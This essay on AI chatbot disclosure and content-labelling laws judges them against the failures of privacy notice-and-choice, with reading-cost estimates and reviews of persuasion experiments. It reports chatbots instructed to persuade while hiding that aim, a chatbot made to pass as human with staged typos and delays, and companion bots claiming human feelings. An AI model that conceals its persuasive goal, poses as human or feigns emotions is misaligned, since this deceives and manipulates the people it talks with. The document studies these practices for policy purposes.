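# Chatbot disclosure and AI-content labels, judged by the failures of notice and choice

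## What went wrong with notice and choice in privacy law?

Laws in California, the European Union and elsewhere now require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content. The notice is usually short, such as a line above a chat window or a small tag on a picture. Privacy law has relied on a similar idea since the 1990s. A company publishes a privacy policy, people in theory read it and decide whether to continue, and the law treats the outcome as their own choice. Scholars have criticized this approach for decades. Their best-known complaint is that nobody reads the policies.

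Some criticisms of privacy policies may apply even to a one-line AI notice. Privacy policies were too long, but they also had other faults, some of which have little to do with length.

### The rule and its origins

Notice and choice is a form of regulation that lets a company use personal data as it likes once it has told people what it does and they have agreed or kept using its service. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove points out in *Murky Consent* (2024) that US law commonly treats a failure to opt out as consent, even from someone who never opened the notice.

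Notice and choice goes back to a 1973 report by the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare on computerized records, but it took its present form online. In the late 1990s, websites began voluntarily posting privacy notices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed the practice and began to treat breaking a promise made in a notice as a deceptive trade practice. It told Congress in 1998 that people could exercise choice "by simply clicking a box on the computer screen." Congress wrote the approach into a banking law the next year, and by 2023 about a dozen states had passed consumer privacy laws that followed it. The European Union goes further and requires an affirmative act of consent, which Solove thinks is better but open to many of the same objections.

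### The cost of reading

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, asked what would happen if Americans actually did what the FTC's approach expected of them. Their formula for the country's annual reading time is

T = p × R × n

where p is the number of internet users, R the average time to read one policy, and n the number of different sites a user visits in a year.

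McDonald and Cranor set p, the number of Americans online, at 221 million. To estimate R, the time it takes to read one policy, they divided 2,514 words, the median length of the policies on 75 popular websites, by a typical reading speed of 250 words a minute, and got about ten minutes. Estimating how many sites a person visits in a year took more guesswork. Nobody seemed to have measured it, so they multiplied a monthly count from the ratings company Nielsen by twelve and cut the result by about 30 percent to allow for return visits, which left 1,462 sites.

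One person therefore needs 1,462 × 10 minutes, or 244 hours a year, about 40 minutes a day. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its inputs produce 244.) The paper prices those hours by valuing time at work at twice the average wage of $17.93 an hour and time at home at a quarter of that wage.

| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per policy | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Sites per person per year | 1,354 | 1,462 | 1,518 |
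| Hours per person per year | 181 | 244 | 304 |
| Cost per person per year | $2,533 | $3,534 | $5,038 |
| Cost to the country per year | $560 billion | $781 billion | $1.1 trillion |

The whole US online advertising industry, the source of many of the privacy worries, took in about $21 billion in 2007.

The dollar figure is less reliable than the hours, since nearly four fifths of it comes from the high price put on working time. Even with half as many sites, reading the policies would take each person 122 hours a year, more than four times as long as the average taxpayer spent on federal income tax in 2000. Skimming policies at the full number of sites would still take 154 hours a year, based on an online study in which 212 participants took about six minutes to find a single simple fact in a policy.

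By the same formula, a twelve-word notice takes about three seconds to read at 250 words a minute, and 1,462 of them take a little over an hour a year. Judged by reading time alone, a one-line notice is much better than a long one.

People did not read the notices. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a study that followed the browsing of over 90,000 American households and found that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software opened the license agreement. The study looked at software licenses, but there is little reason to think people opened privacy policies much more often.

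### Why reading would not have been enough

Solove made the broader case against notice and choice in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Harvard Law Review, 2013). The essay separates cognitive problems, which come from how people make decisions, from structural problems, which would remain even if everyone were rational and well informed.

The first cognitive problem is that people don't read privacy policies. Those who do don't understand them, those who understand them mostly lack the expertise to judge the consequences, and the few who have it are still subject to ordinary human biases, such as preferring an immediate benefit to protection from a vague later harm. People also start from false beliefs, so the mere presence of a notice can mislead them, whatever its text. In a 2005 survey that Solove cites, 75 percent wrongly thought that a website with a privacy policy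 could not share their information with other sites or companies.

One structural problem is scale. Solove compares the internet user to a student whose teachers each assign a reasonable evening's reading, all for the same evening. The total is too much to read, though no single company is at fault or can fix it. Another problem is aggregation. Someone reveals one harmless fact today and another next year, and a company combines the two to infer a third that the person would never have disclosed. Better wording can't help people weigh this risk when they make a choice, because nobody can know at that point what later combinations will reveal.

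Solove's consent dilemma is that individual consent does not protect people, but letting the law decide which uses of data to allow takes away their freedom to choose. He gives the example of a person with bulimia who wants to write publicly about the illness, knowing that employers may read the account. A rule against it would protect that person only by restricting their freedom. In the 2013 essay Solove found no clear way out of the dilemma. *Murky Consent*, published eleven years later, proposes keeping consent but giving it much less legal force, so that a company that obtains it still owes its users duties such as loyalty and avoiding unreasonable risk.

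Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider extended the criticism from privacy to mandatory disclosure in general, first in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) and then in a 2014 book. Bubb, reviewing the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, summarizes the argument: most people dislike making complicated decisions, disclosures seldom simplify them, and lawmakers' fondness for disclosure makes matters worse. Each new disclosure also competes with existing ones for readers' attention. This should worry anyone proposing even a short notice, because drafters tend to judge a notice without considering the others its readers face.

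Defenders of notice reply that critics have mostly shown that bad notices fail. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in 2012 for "visceral" notice, which people would feel rather than read, and pointed to graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Solove doubts that this would work for privacy, since cancer is concrete and most privacy harms are not. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 transparency policies and, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found that disclosure often fails or even backfires, but can work if its designers build it around the people who will use it and make it last.

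### What happened when notices got shorter

Researchers have tested several times whether shortening and standardizing privacy notices would make them easier to understand. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues compared three formats for six companies' policies: ordinary text, a short summary above the full policy, and a brief bulleted report. The last two were standardized. Solove quotes their conclusion that participants could not reliably understand the companies' practices in any of the formats.

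Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether the format of a privacy policy affects what people understand and reveal. A market research firm surveyed people for them about risky sexual behavior, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, ranging from one that followed every recommended practice (clear titles, concrete examples, a readable font) to one that followed none. A control group saw a blank screen. The policy's terms were bad for respondents, because the researchers would sell the data and pass it to insurers. The format had little or no effect on what people understood, what they revealed, or what rights they thought they had. Respondents who saw the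 policy were happy with it, and the control group was also happy with the blank screen.

Ben-Shahar had already published the view that disclosure is useless, and the two researchers circulated a draft before collecting their data because they expected readers to be suspicious. The more serious doubt is that hardly anyone may have read the policy. In that case, the experiment shows that formatting does not make people read, but gives little evidence of what a notice does once someone has read it.

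Notice can fail even when people read it. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler gave 1,441 American social media and email users excerpts from Facebook's and Google's policies, some vague and some explicit. They had evidence that people read the excerpts closely, but the wording made no measurable difference. With either version, people found Google's scanning of their email creepy and assumed they had agreed to it. People brought their own expectations about what companies could do, and the text did not change those expectations.

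McDonald and Cranor mention contrary evidence from an experiment with Privacy Finder, a search engine that put an icon beside each result to show how well the site's policy matched the user's preferences. Shoppers paid more to buy from sites with better ratings. The icon was simple, but it also let people compare sellers while buying, which the simplified policies in the Chicago survey could not do.

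Restaurant hygiene grades are the classic example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades, based on health inspections, to display in their windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie's *The Effect of Information* (2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that grading cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 percent. Inspection scores also rose, and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene.

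The health result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so admissions fell from an unusually high peak. The same apparent effect appeared in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. The grades are still a good example of design, because customers see a single letter at the door and can easily choose another restaurant nearby. But they are much weaker evidence that a simple label improves public health than their reputation suggests.

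A simple label can also mislead. In the late 1990s the FTC had high hopes for privacy seals, easily recognized badges that certifying companies such as TRUSTe awarded to websites. But one study that McDonald and Cranor cite found that sites with TRUSTe's seal typically had less protective policies than sites without it.

### When the discloser is the problem

The problems described so far concern the people who read disclosures. Shen and colleagues study the companies that have to disclose and the officials who check on them. They examine rules on AI training data, such as a California law that makes developers post high-level summaries of the datasets used to train their systems, and find three gaps between such rules and the results lawmakers want.

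The specification gap is the difference between a rule's goal and what the rule makes companies publish. For example, a summary can reveal that a dataset contains personal information, but some goals require access to the data itself, even if only through a query that returns yes or no for a given document. The enforcement gap is the lack of a way to check that a disclosure is true. An outsider who can only query a finished model cannot learn whether the people in its training data consented. The impact gap, which the paper also calls the outcome gap, occurs when a company complies fully and accurately but neither its conduct nor the public's understanding changes.

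Privacy notices did better on that last gap than their reputation suggests. Solove remarks that their largest practical effect may have been on the companies that wrote them. Even if nobody read a notice, the company had to find out what it did with people's data in order to draft it, and many financial institutions did this for the first time.

### Five tests for a disclosure

The privacy experience suggests five questions to ask of any disclosure, an AI notice included.

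1. Can people afford to read it? The cost is the time per notice multiplied by the number of notices, so even a very short one can become expensive if enough companies have to show it often enough.
2. Do they understand it? This includes what they infer from the notice being there, which is where the words "privacy policy" misled three quarters of the people in the 2005 survey.
3. Does it tell them something new that they can act on? A diner who sees a C in the window can eat elsewhere. A user who learns that a company shares data with "trusted third parties" has learned almost nothing, and may have no other company to turn to.
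4. Does it survive repetition? Most experiments show people a notice once, while real users see the same message for years, as anyone who has clicked away a cookie banner knows.
5. Does it change what the discloser does? A notice that no customer reads can pass this test if writing it forces a company to look at its own conduct, and a notice that everyone reads can fail it if nobody checks whether it is true.

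## What do AI disclosure laws require, and do they share the faults of privacy notices?

AI disclosure laws require much shorter notices than privacy law did. The laws differ a good deal in who has to give the notice, when, and what a company gains by giving it. Some are closer than others to notice and choice in what the company gains.

### California's BOT Act

California passed one of the earliest of these laws in 2018, when the main worry was fake accounts on social media. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), usually called the BOT Act, took effect on July 1, 2019. It defines a bot as an automated online account where all, or substantially all, of the actions or posts are not the work of a person. An account that a human runs with heavy help from software may therefore fall outside the law.

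Using a bot is unlawful only if the person behind it intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The purpose must be to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. A bot that poses as a happy customer and falsely claims to have slept well on a mattress in order to sell it meets all these conditions. A bot that poses as a human clerk but gives accurate delivery dates probably doesn't, because the content is true. The Act doesn't cover a bot that poses as a lonely person's new friend and sells nothing.

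Someone who meets every condition for liability under the Act can still avoid it by disclosing that the bot is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform. The Act imposes no duties on hosting companies or social networks.

The Act sets no penalty and doesn't itself give individuals a right to sue. A lawsuit would most likely be brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice. No enforcement case has become well known since 2019, but the Act may have been used in warning letters or quiet settlements, which would leave little trace.

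Some legislators thought it needed strengthening. A 2025 bill would have required bots to identify themselves before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). It would also have added a civil penalty, which the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) warned could lead to more lawsuits. The Judiciary Committee backed the bill 13–0, but it stalled in committee that August, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

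### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is much broader. Its Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires no proof of an intent to deceive. It divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, as the maker of a chatbot does. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as an advertising agency does when it generates a video.

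Much of the practical detail comes from guidelines by the European Commission, the EU's executive. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The text came out on July 20 in the Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), but the Commission had approved only the content. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) put off formal adoption until every language version was ready. By November 5, the translations were on the web page of the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The EU's Official Journal published the guidelines on November 12, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from a documentation center at the University of Valencia, so the Commission had adopted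 them by then, about three months after the duties began.

Providers of chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems must build in an identity notice, which tells people by the start of the interaction that they are interacting with an AI system. An AI agent that makes bookings or sends emails should disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A provider can leave the notice out if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. The exception covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, but not a help-desk chatbot or a robotic pet that closely imitates a real one.

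Providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text must also put a machine-readable mark in the output, such as a watermark or metadata, that software can detect but people usually cannot see. They must supply a way to detect the mark, and the mark and detection method together must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Spell-checking, translation, red-eye removal and source code need no mark, but an AI summary of an article does.

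Deployers must add a content label, a sign that people can see or hear, to deepfakes. These are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble something real and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "something real" broadly enough to include an invented person who could plausibly exist, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional can carry a less intrusive disclosure.

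Deployers must also label AI text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A quick grammar check does not count as review. Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when a system is inferring their emotions or sorting them into categories from biometric data. All these duties have exceptions for certain law enforcement uses, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself as AI.

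The most obvious gap is private use. Article 50 does not require someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media to label it, although the provider of the tool must still mark the output. A platform that only carries the content is not a deployer, so Article 50 does not require it to label the deepfake either.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period ended the day an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools began.

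A voluntary Code of Practice covers the marks and content labels. The European Commission published the final version on June 10 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). It calls for providers to use several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the law by following it. Those that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate, and the Commission expects them to compare those measures with the Code's.

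### What the guidelines take from the old critique

The European Commission seems to have known what went wrong with privacy notices when it wrote its guidelines. A disclosure that appears only in the terms of use does not count because, the Commission observes, users often don't read them. "Services on this website use AI" is too general. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too vague, and saying that the system "uses LLMs" (large language models) doesn't tell people what they are dealing with. The Commission recommends putting the notice near the box where people type. It favors standard icons, which take less mental effort and are easier to recognize. It also asks providers to avoid "banner blindness," in which people see so many notices that they stop noticing them.

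For most chatbots, one prominent notice before the first interaction is probably enough. But periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for children and other vulnerable people, for AI companions, and for financial, legal and health advice, which covers many of the chatbots that consumers use. The guidelines are also a little unclear about what "first" means, because one passage refers to the first interaction with a particular person and another to the start of each session. Someone who opens the same chatbot five times a day would see a single notice under the first reading and five a day under the second.

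Chatbot providers also do not have to use the recommended standard design and may choose any technique that is clear and timely. By contrast, the restaurant grades in Los Angeles were easy to use partly because every restaurant displayed the same kind of letter.

### Other laws

Other governments have made different choices about who has to disclose and what sets off the duty.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Enforcement |
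|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | Businesses dealing with consumers | A clear notice if a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot is human | State unfair trade practices law |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | An identity notice if a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, a reminder at least every three hours | Private lawsuits, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
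| California SB 942 (2024, amended 2025) | Makers of generative AI with over a million monthly users | Hidden marks in images, video and audio, an optional visible label, and a free detection tool | $5,000 per violation per day |
| China's labeling measures (2025) | AI services, platforms and people who post | Visible labels and hidden metadata | Regulators, under existing laws |

Maine's law drops the BOT Act's requirement of intent, so it's enough that a reasonable consumer might be misled. California made a similar change for companion chatbots, systems designed to meet people's social needs. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), a September statute on customer service chatbots, describes both this reasonable-person test and the BOT Act's older rule about misleading people to make a sale in its summary of existing law. Since January 2026, SB 243 has required the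 three-hourly reminders, which must also suggest a break and so are partly an attempt to change behavior. SB 243 also goes beyond notice by requiring operators to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

SB 942 was due to take effect in January 2026, but an amendment California enacted in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB853*, 2025) moved the date to August 2, 2026, the same day as Article 50. The amendment also requires large online platforms, from January 2027, to look for provenance data in uploads and show users what they find.

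Since September 2025, China has required platforms to check uploaded files for metadata showing that they came from an AI system, and to label the content as AI-generated if they find it. If a platform finds no such metadata but the person posting declares that AI made the content, the label reads "possibly" generated. If the platform's own software only detects signs of AI, the label reads "suspected."

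### What the new notices cost to read

McDonald and Cranor's method also works for AI notices:

hours per year = seconds per notice × notices per day × 365 ÷ 3,600

One wording the European Commission suggests, "You are interacting with an AI system," has seven words and takes about 1.7 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Someone who sees ten such notices a day spends about 1.7 hours a year reading them.

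Content labels are even shorter, but a person scrolling through a feed could see far more of them. At half a second each, 150 labels a day would take about 7.6 hours a year. These daily counts are illustrative guesses, and the true numbers will vary enormously from person to person. Together, the notices and labels would take about 9.3 hours a year, less than 4 percent of the 244 hours that McDonald and Cranor calculated for privacy policies. A person would have to see about 4,800 labels a day to reach that figure.

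Total reading time is now small, and it comes from many short notices rather than fewer long policies. McDonald and Cranor estimated that a person encounters 1,462 policies a year, each taking about ten minutes to read. In the estimate here, a person encounters 58,400 notices and labels a year, forty times as many, and almost none takes more than two seconds. Cutting the identity notice from seven words to four would save about three quarters of an hour a year, while doubling the number of content labels would add 7.6 hours. Lawmakers who want to limit the burden should therefore worry more about how often notices appear than about how long they are.

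The rules increase the number of labels. An identity notice can appear once per session, but every deepfake must be labeled for every person who sees it.

Disclosures also burden people in ways other than reading time. Callers can't skim a spoken notice on a phone line, which takes a couple of seconds, and a pop-up that needs a click interrupts what the person was doing.

### Letting software do the reading

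Machine-readable marks move some of the reading from people to software. An image generator embeds a mark when it makes a picture. When someone uploads the picture, the platform's software can look for the mark and add a content label, or a viewer with doubts can run the file through a detector. People must be informed "at first exposure", which for these marks the European Commission counts from the moment a person opens the detection tool to check something. Someone who never wonders where a picture came from spends no time on the disclosure.

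Text is harder to mark because plain text has no place to store metadata. A text watermark usually shifts the model's word choices slightly, which leaves a statistical pattern that software can find. Uuk (2026) reported in August, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

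The Privacy Finder search engine was a small version of this idea in privacy law, and it spared shoppers from reading privacy policies. But few websites had a legal reason to make their policies readable by software, whereas AI providers in the EU now risk a fine if they leave out the mark.

The weakness is that several steps have to succeed. The mark has to survive cropping, compression and deliberate attempts to remove it, and then a platform has to look for it and show the result. Article 50 makes the provider responsible for the mark but does not require platforms that merely carry the content to preserve it or pass the information on. The Commission's guidelines only encourage them to do so. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks from the content they carry, and lists prominent labels as one possible measure. China's rules and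 California's amended law put the duty on platforms more directly.

### Does the consent dilemma return?

The other half of the privacy critique was Solove's consent dilemma, the difficulty of either relying on people's consent or overriding it. AI notices mostly avoid this problem because they seldom include a request for consent. For example, people don't have to agree to anything when a photograph is labeled, and they have usually seen the picture by the time they read the label.

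Disclosure under Article 50 also doesn't amount to permission. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the article as requiring transparency about AI, not restricting it. Other rules impose restrictions, and a notice doesn't lift them. The AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work, even if the employer discloses it. A deepfake that infringes a trademark still infringes it when labeled. The new ban on nudification tools makes an exception when the person in the image explicitly consents, but labeling the image for viewers makes no difference.

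The BOT Act is closer to notice and choice, because a company that discloses its bot is immune from liability under the Act. A seller whose bot identifies itself and then lies about the product has not violated the Act, though it may well have broken other laws, which the Act leaves in place. Maine's law works similarly, since its prohibition no longer applies once the consumer has received clear notice. Even so, disclosure achieves more here than in privacy law. It at least stops a company from passing its bot off as human, whereas a company that published a privacy policy could keep collecting and selling data, the very practice people objected to.

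A notice still gives people little choice if there is no human to turn to, and Article 50 does not require a company to offer one. A customer whose bank handles complaints only through a chatbot will read the notice and carry on, much as people once did with the privacy policy of the only service that suited them. The customer can still trust the chatbot less, check its answers, or keep a record of any promises they contain. The European Commission says one purpose of the identity notice is to help people adjust their trust in the system and avoid relying on it too much. Experiments can test whether people do so.

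## Does telling people that a chatbot is an AI change what they do?

In an experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), *Machines vs. Humans*, telling customers at the start of a sales call that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80 percent. More than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to get a call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, and some of those called by the bot were told what it was at the start, some were told later and some were never told, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. The undisclosed bot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Customers who were told at the start were curt, had shorter calls, and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as the undisclosed one.

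Most of them probably didn't know they were talking to a bot before the notice. A bot that sells as well as a good salesperson can easily pass for one on the phone, and few people in 2019 were used to fluent machines. Luo and colleagues found that previous experience with AI reduced the effect, so it might well be smaller now. Disclosing later in the call also reduced it, which gives sellers a reason to delay, but Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the notice by the start of the interaction.

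### When people already know

Seven years later, a similar notice had no measurable effect on persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran an experiment with 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each person rated their support for one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, chatted with a bot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that aim. They described the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

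One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, and then a banner above and below the chat. A third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure, which tells people what an AI system has been instructed to achieve. The disclosure warned that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including the order to conceal the goal. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

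| | No notice | Identity notice | Identity notice plus intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift toward the bot's position (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Correctly recalled the disclosure | n/a | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Openly disagreed with the bot in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference. Before collecting any data, they decided to treat the two groups as practically the same if the notice changed persuasion by less than 3.7 points in either direction. The results ruled out a larger change either way. After adjusting for people's starting views and the policy they discussed, they estimated the effect of the notice at 0.06 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from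 −1.97 to 2.08. The notice may still have removed up to two points, about a sixth, of the bot's 12.6-point effect, but a large protective effect is very unlikely.

Nearly everyone who was shown the notice recalled it. But nearly everyone in the group without a notice also knew that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30 percent of that group remembered a notice they had never seen. People read and understood the notice but learned nothing new from it. Privacy policies failed for a different reason, because they often contained facts that people didn't know but hardly anyone read them. Shortening the text helps with that problem but not with a notice whose only fact people already know.

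People taking an online survey can easily guess that a polished chat partner is a machine, so the result may not apply to phone calls or social media accounts. It probably applies to many ordinary chatbots. Article 50's exception for obvious AI is so narrow that many of these chatbots will have to carry a notice their users don't need.

### When people think they are talking to a person

An identity notice might have more effect on people who would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. Two experiments on conspiracy beliefs give conflicting evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert." Confidence in the conspiracy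 theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and the description of the partner made no significant difference.

The deception only partly worked. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent later wrote comments showing they thought it was human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. People seem to have been persuaded by the facts and arguments, regardless of who they thought was presenting them.

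Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that a chatbot changed people's minds less when they knew it was an AI. They had Anthropic's Claude debate a conspiracy theory with people who held negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 among those who believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretense, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

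The true gap may be smaller, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade. But it is reasonable to think that an identity notice can reduce persuasion when people would otherwise believe their partner is human, at least on a subject as personal as health. That reduction isn't always welcome, because in both experiments the bot argued against poorly supported beliefs, and a notice that made it less persuasive would have left people more confident in them.

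### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

The intent disclosure cut the bot's effect roughly in half, reducing the shift in attitudes by 6.83 points compared with the identity notice alone (95 percent confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated a reduction for all 60 policies, but their method pulls each policy's estimate toward the average, so this is weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments would be. People who saw the intent disclosure looked harder for flaws in the bot's arguments and felt more manipulated, but were not significantly angrier. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice.

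Other experiments support the idea that a warning works when it adds something people didn't know. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics reduced both how much people's beliefs changed and how much they trusted the bot's intentions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison warned some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28 percent. Here too, people wrote more and argued more. But a warning about a speaker's motives doesn't show whether the arguments are sound. ChatGPT had been instructed to stay truthful and correct economic misconceptions, so the warning made people resist information that most economists would accept.

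Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only one model with one persuasive strategy, on policies they picked because people's views on them were easy to shift. Participants had to chat for at least two rounds, whereas people outside an experiment could read the disclosure and close the window. Each participant also saw the disclosure only once, and someone who sees the same warning every day may stop responding to it.

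The disclosure also combined the bot's purpose, its method and its order to hide that purpose, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The order to hide the purpose may account for much of the effect, since it is alarming to learn that a bot was told to deceive. An honest campaign would have no such order to reveal, so its disclosure might have less effect.

Which part of the bundle works also matters because it affects how long people spend reading. The card was roughly 200 words, which takes about 48 seconds to read. Reading ten of these a day would take 49 hours a year, compared with 1.7 hours for ten seven-word identity notices a day. The banner in the chat gave the main point in eleven words, but everyone who saw it had already seen the card, so the experiment can't show whether the banner alone would have been enough.

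Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising. Those rules require advertisers to label political ads and name their sponsors. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain their main criteria and the logic behind them. The rules don't cover chatbots, but a similar law could require the company or campaign behind a persuasive bot to disclose the bot's purpose and instructions along with the notice that it is an AI.

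The deployer would write the disclosure, so a campaign could describe its purpose as "providing information about housing policy," which might be true but would warn nobody. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare a stated purpose with the bot's written instructions, which is easier than proving what its owner intended. But a company could train a model to favor its products without putting that in the instructions, and an audit of the instructions would miss it.

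People who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. An honest persuader, such as a health agency encouraging vaccination, might face the same reaction if it used a chatbot, and might therefore decide not to.

### Reminders in companion chatbots

Users of companion chatbots usually know from the start that they are talking to software, but lawmakers worry that they will become too attached anyway. California's SB 243 requires reminders every three hours only for users known to be minors. New York requires them for all users, and its reminder must also say that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *How to signal chatbots aren't human*).

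Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticized such rules in a February 2026 opinion article, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could therefore encourage the dependence it was meant to prevent. It could also distress a lonely person by pointing out that their one source of support isn't a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that in the most extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

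*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) gives some support to the first part of the argument. Among teenagers who used companion chatbots, knowing that the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. The claim that reminders cause harm is more speculative. A reminder that tells users what they already know can hurt them or deepen their attachment only by bringing the fact to mind at a bad moment. That is plausible, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo infer it from research on relationships and self-disclosure, and they call for studies of when reminders help and when they should stop.

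The best case for reminding users that a chatbot is an AI is that chatbots keep suggesting otherwise. In the diary study *Generative Confidants* (2026), chatbots regularly claimed to have feelings or to be present with the user. One wrote, "I feel this in my bones." Many participants also got repeated assurances that the bot would be there whenever they needed it. A person who knows that a companion is software can still lose sight of it after an hour of such messages. A 2026 review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, concludes that a single notice may not prevent attachment and suggests reminders during emotionally charged exchanges, along with limits on how the bot behaves. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, however, think a reminder is most likely to hurt during those exchanges.

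No published trial appears to have randomly assigned some companion users to receive regular reminders that they are talking to an AI and others to receive none. The nearest evidence is *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, 492 people went through an exchange designed to build a relationship quickly, with replies written in advance by either a human or an AI. In emotional conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to the human partners, but only when they thought the AI was human. So a label can weaken a bond as it forms between strangers, but the experiments don't show what a reminder would do to someone who has talked to the same companion for months and always knew it was an AI.

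Changing how the chatbot behaves may be more promising than adding reminders. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), relationship-seeking AI raised every measure of users' attachment, including their reliance on it. A rule against chatbots claiming to have human feelings would address one source of the problem directly, without interrupting a distressed person with a reminder.

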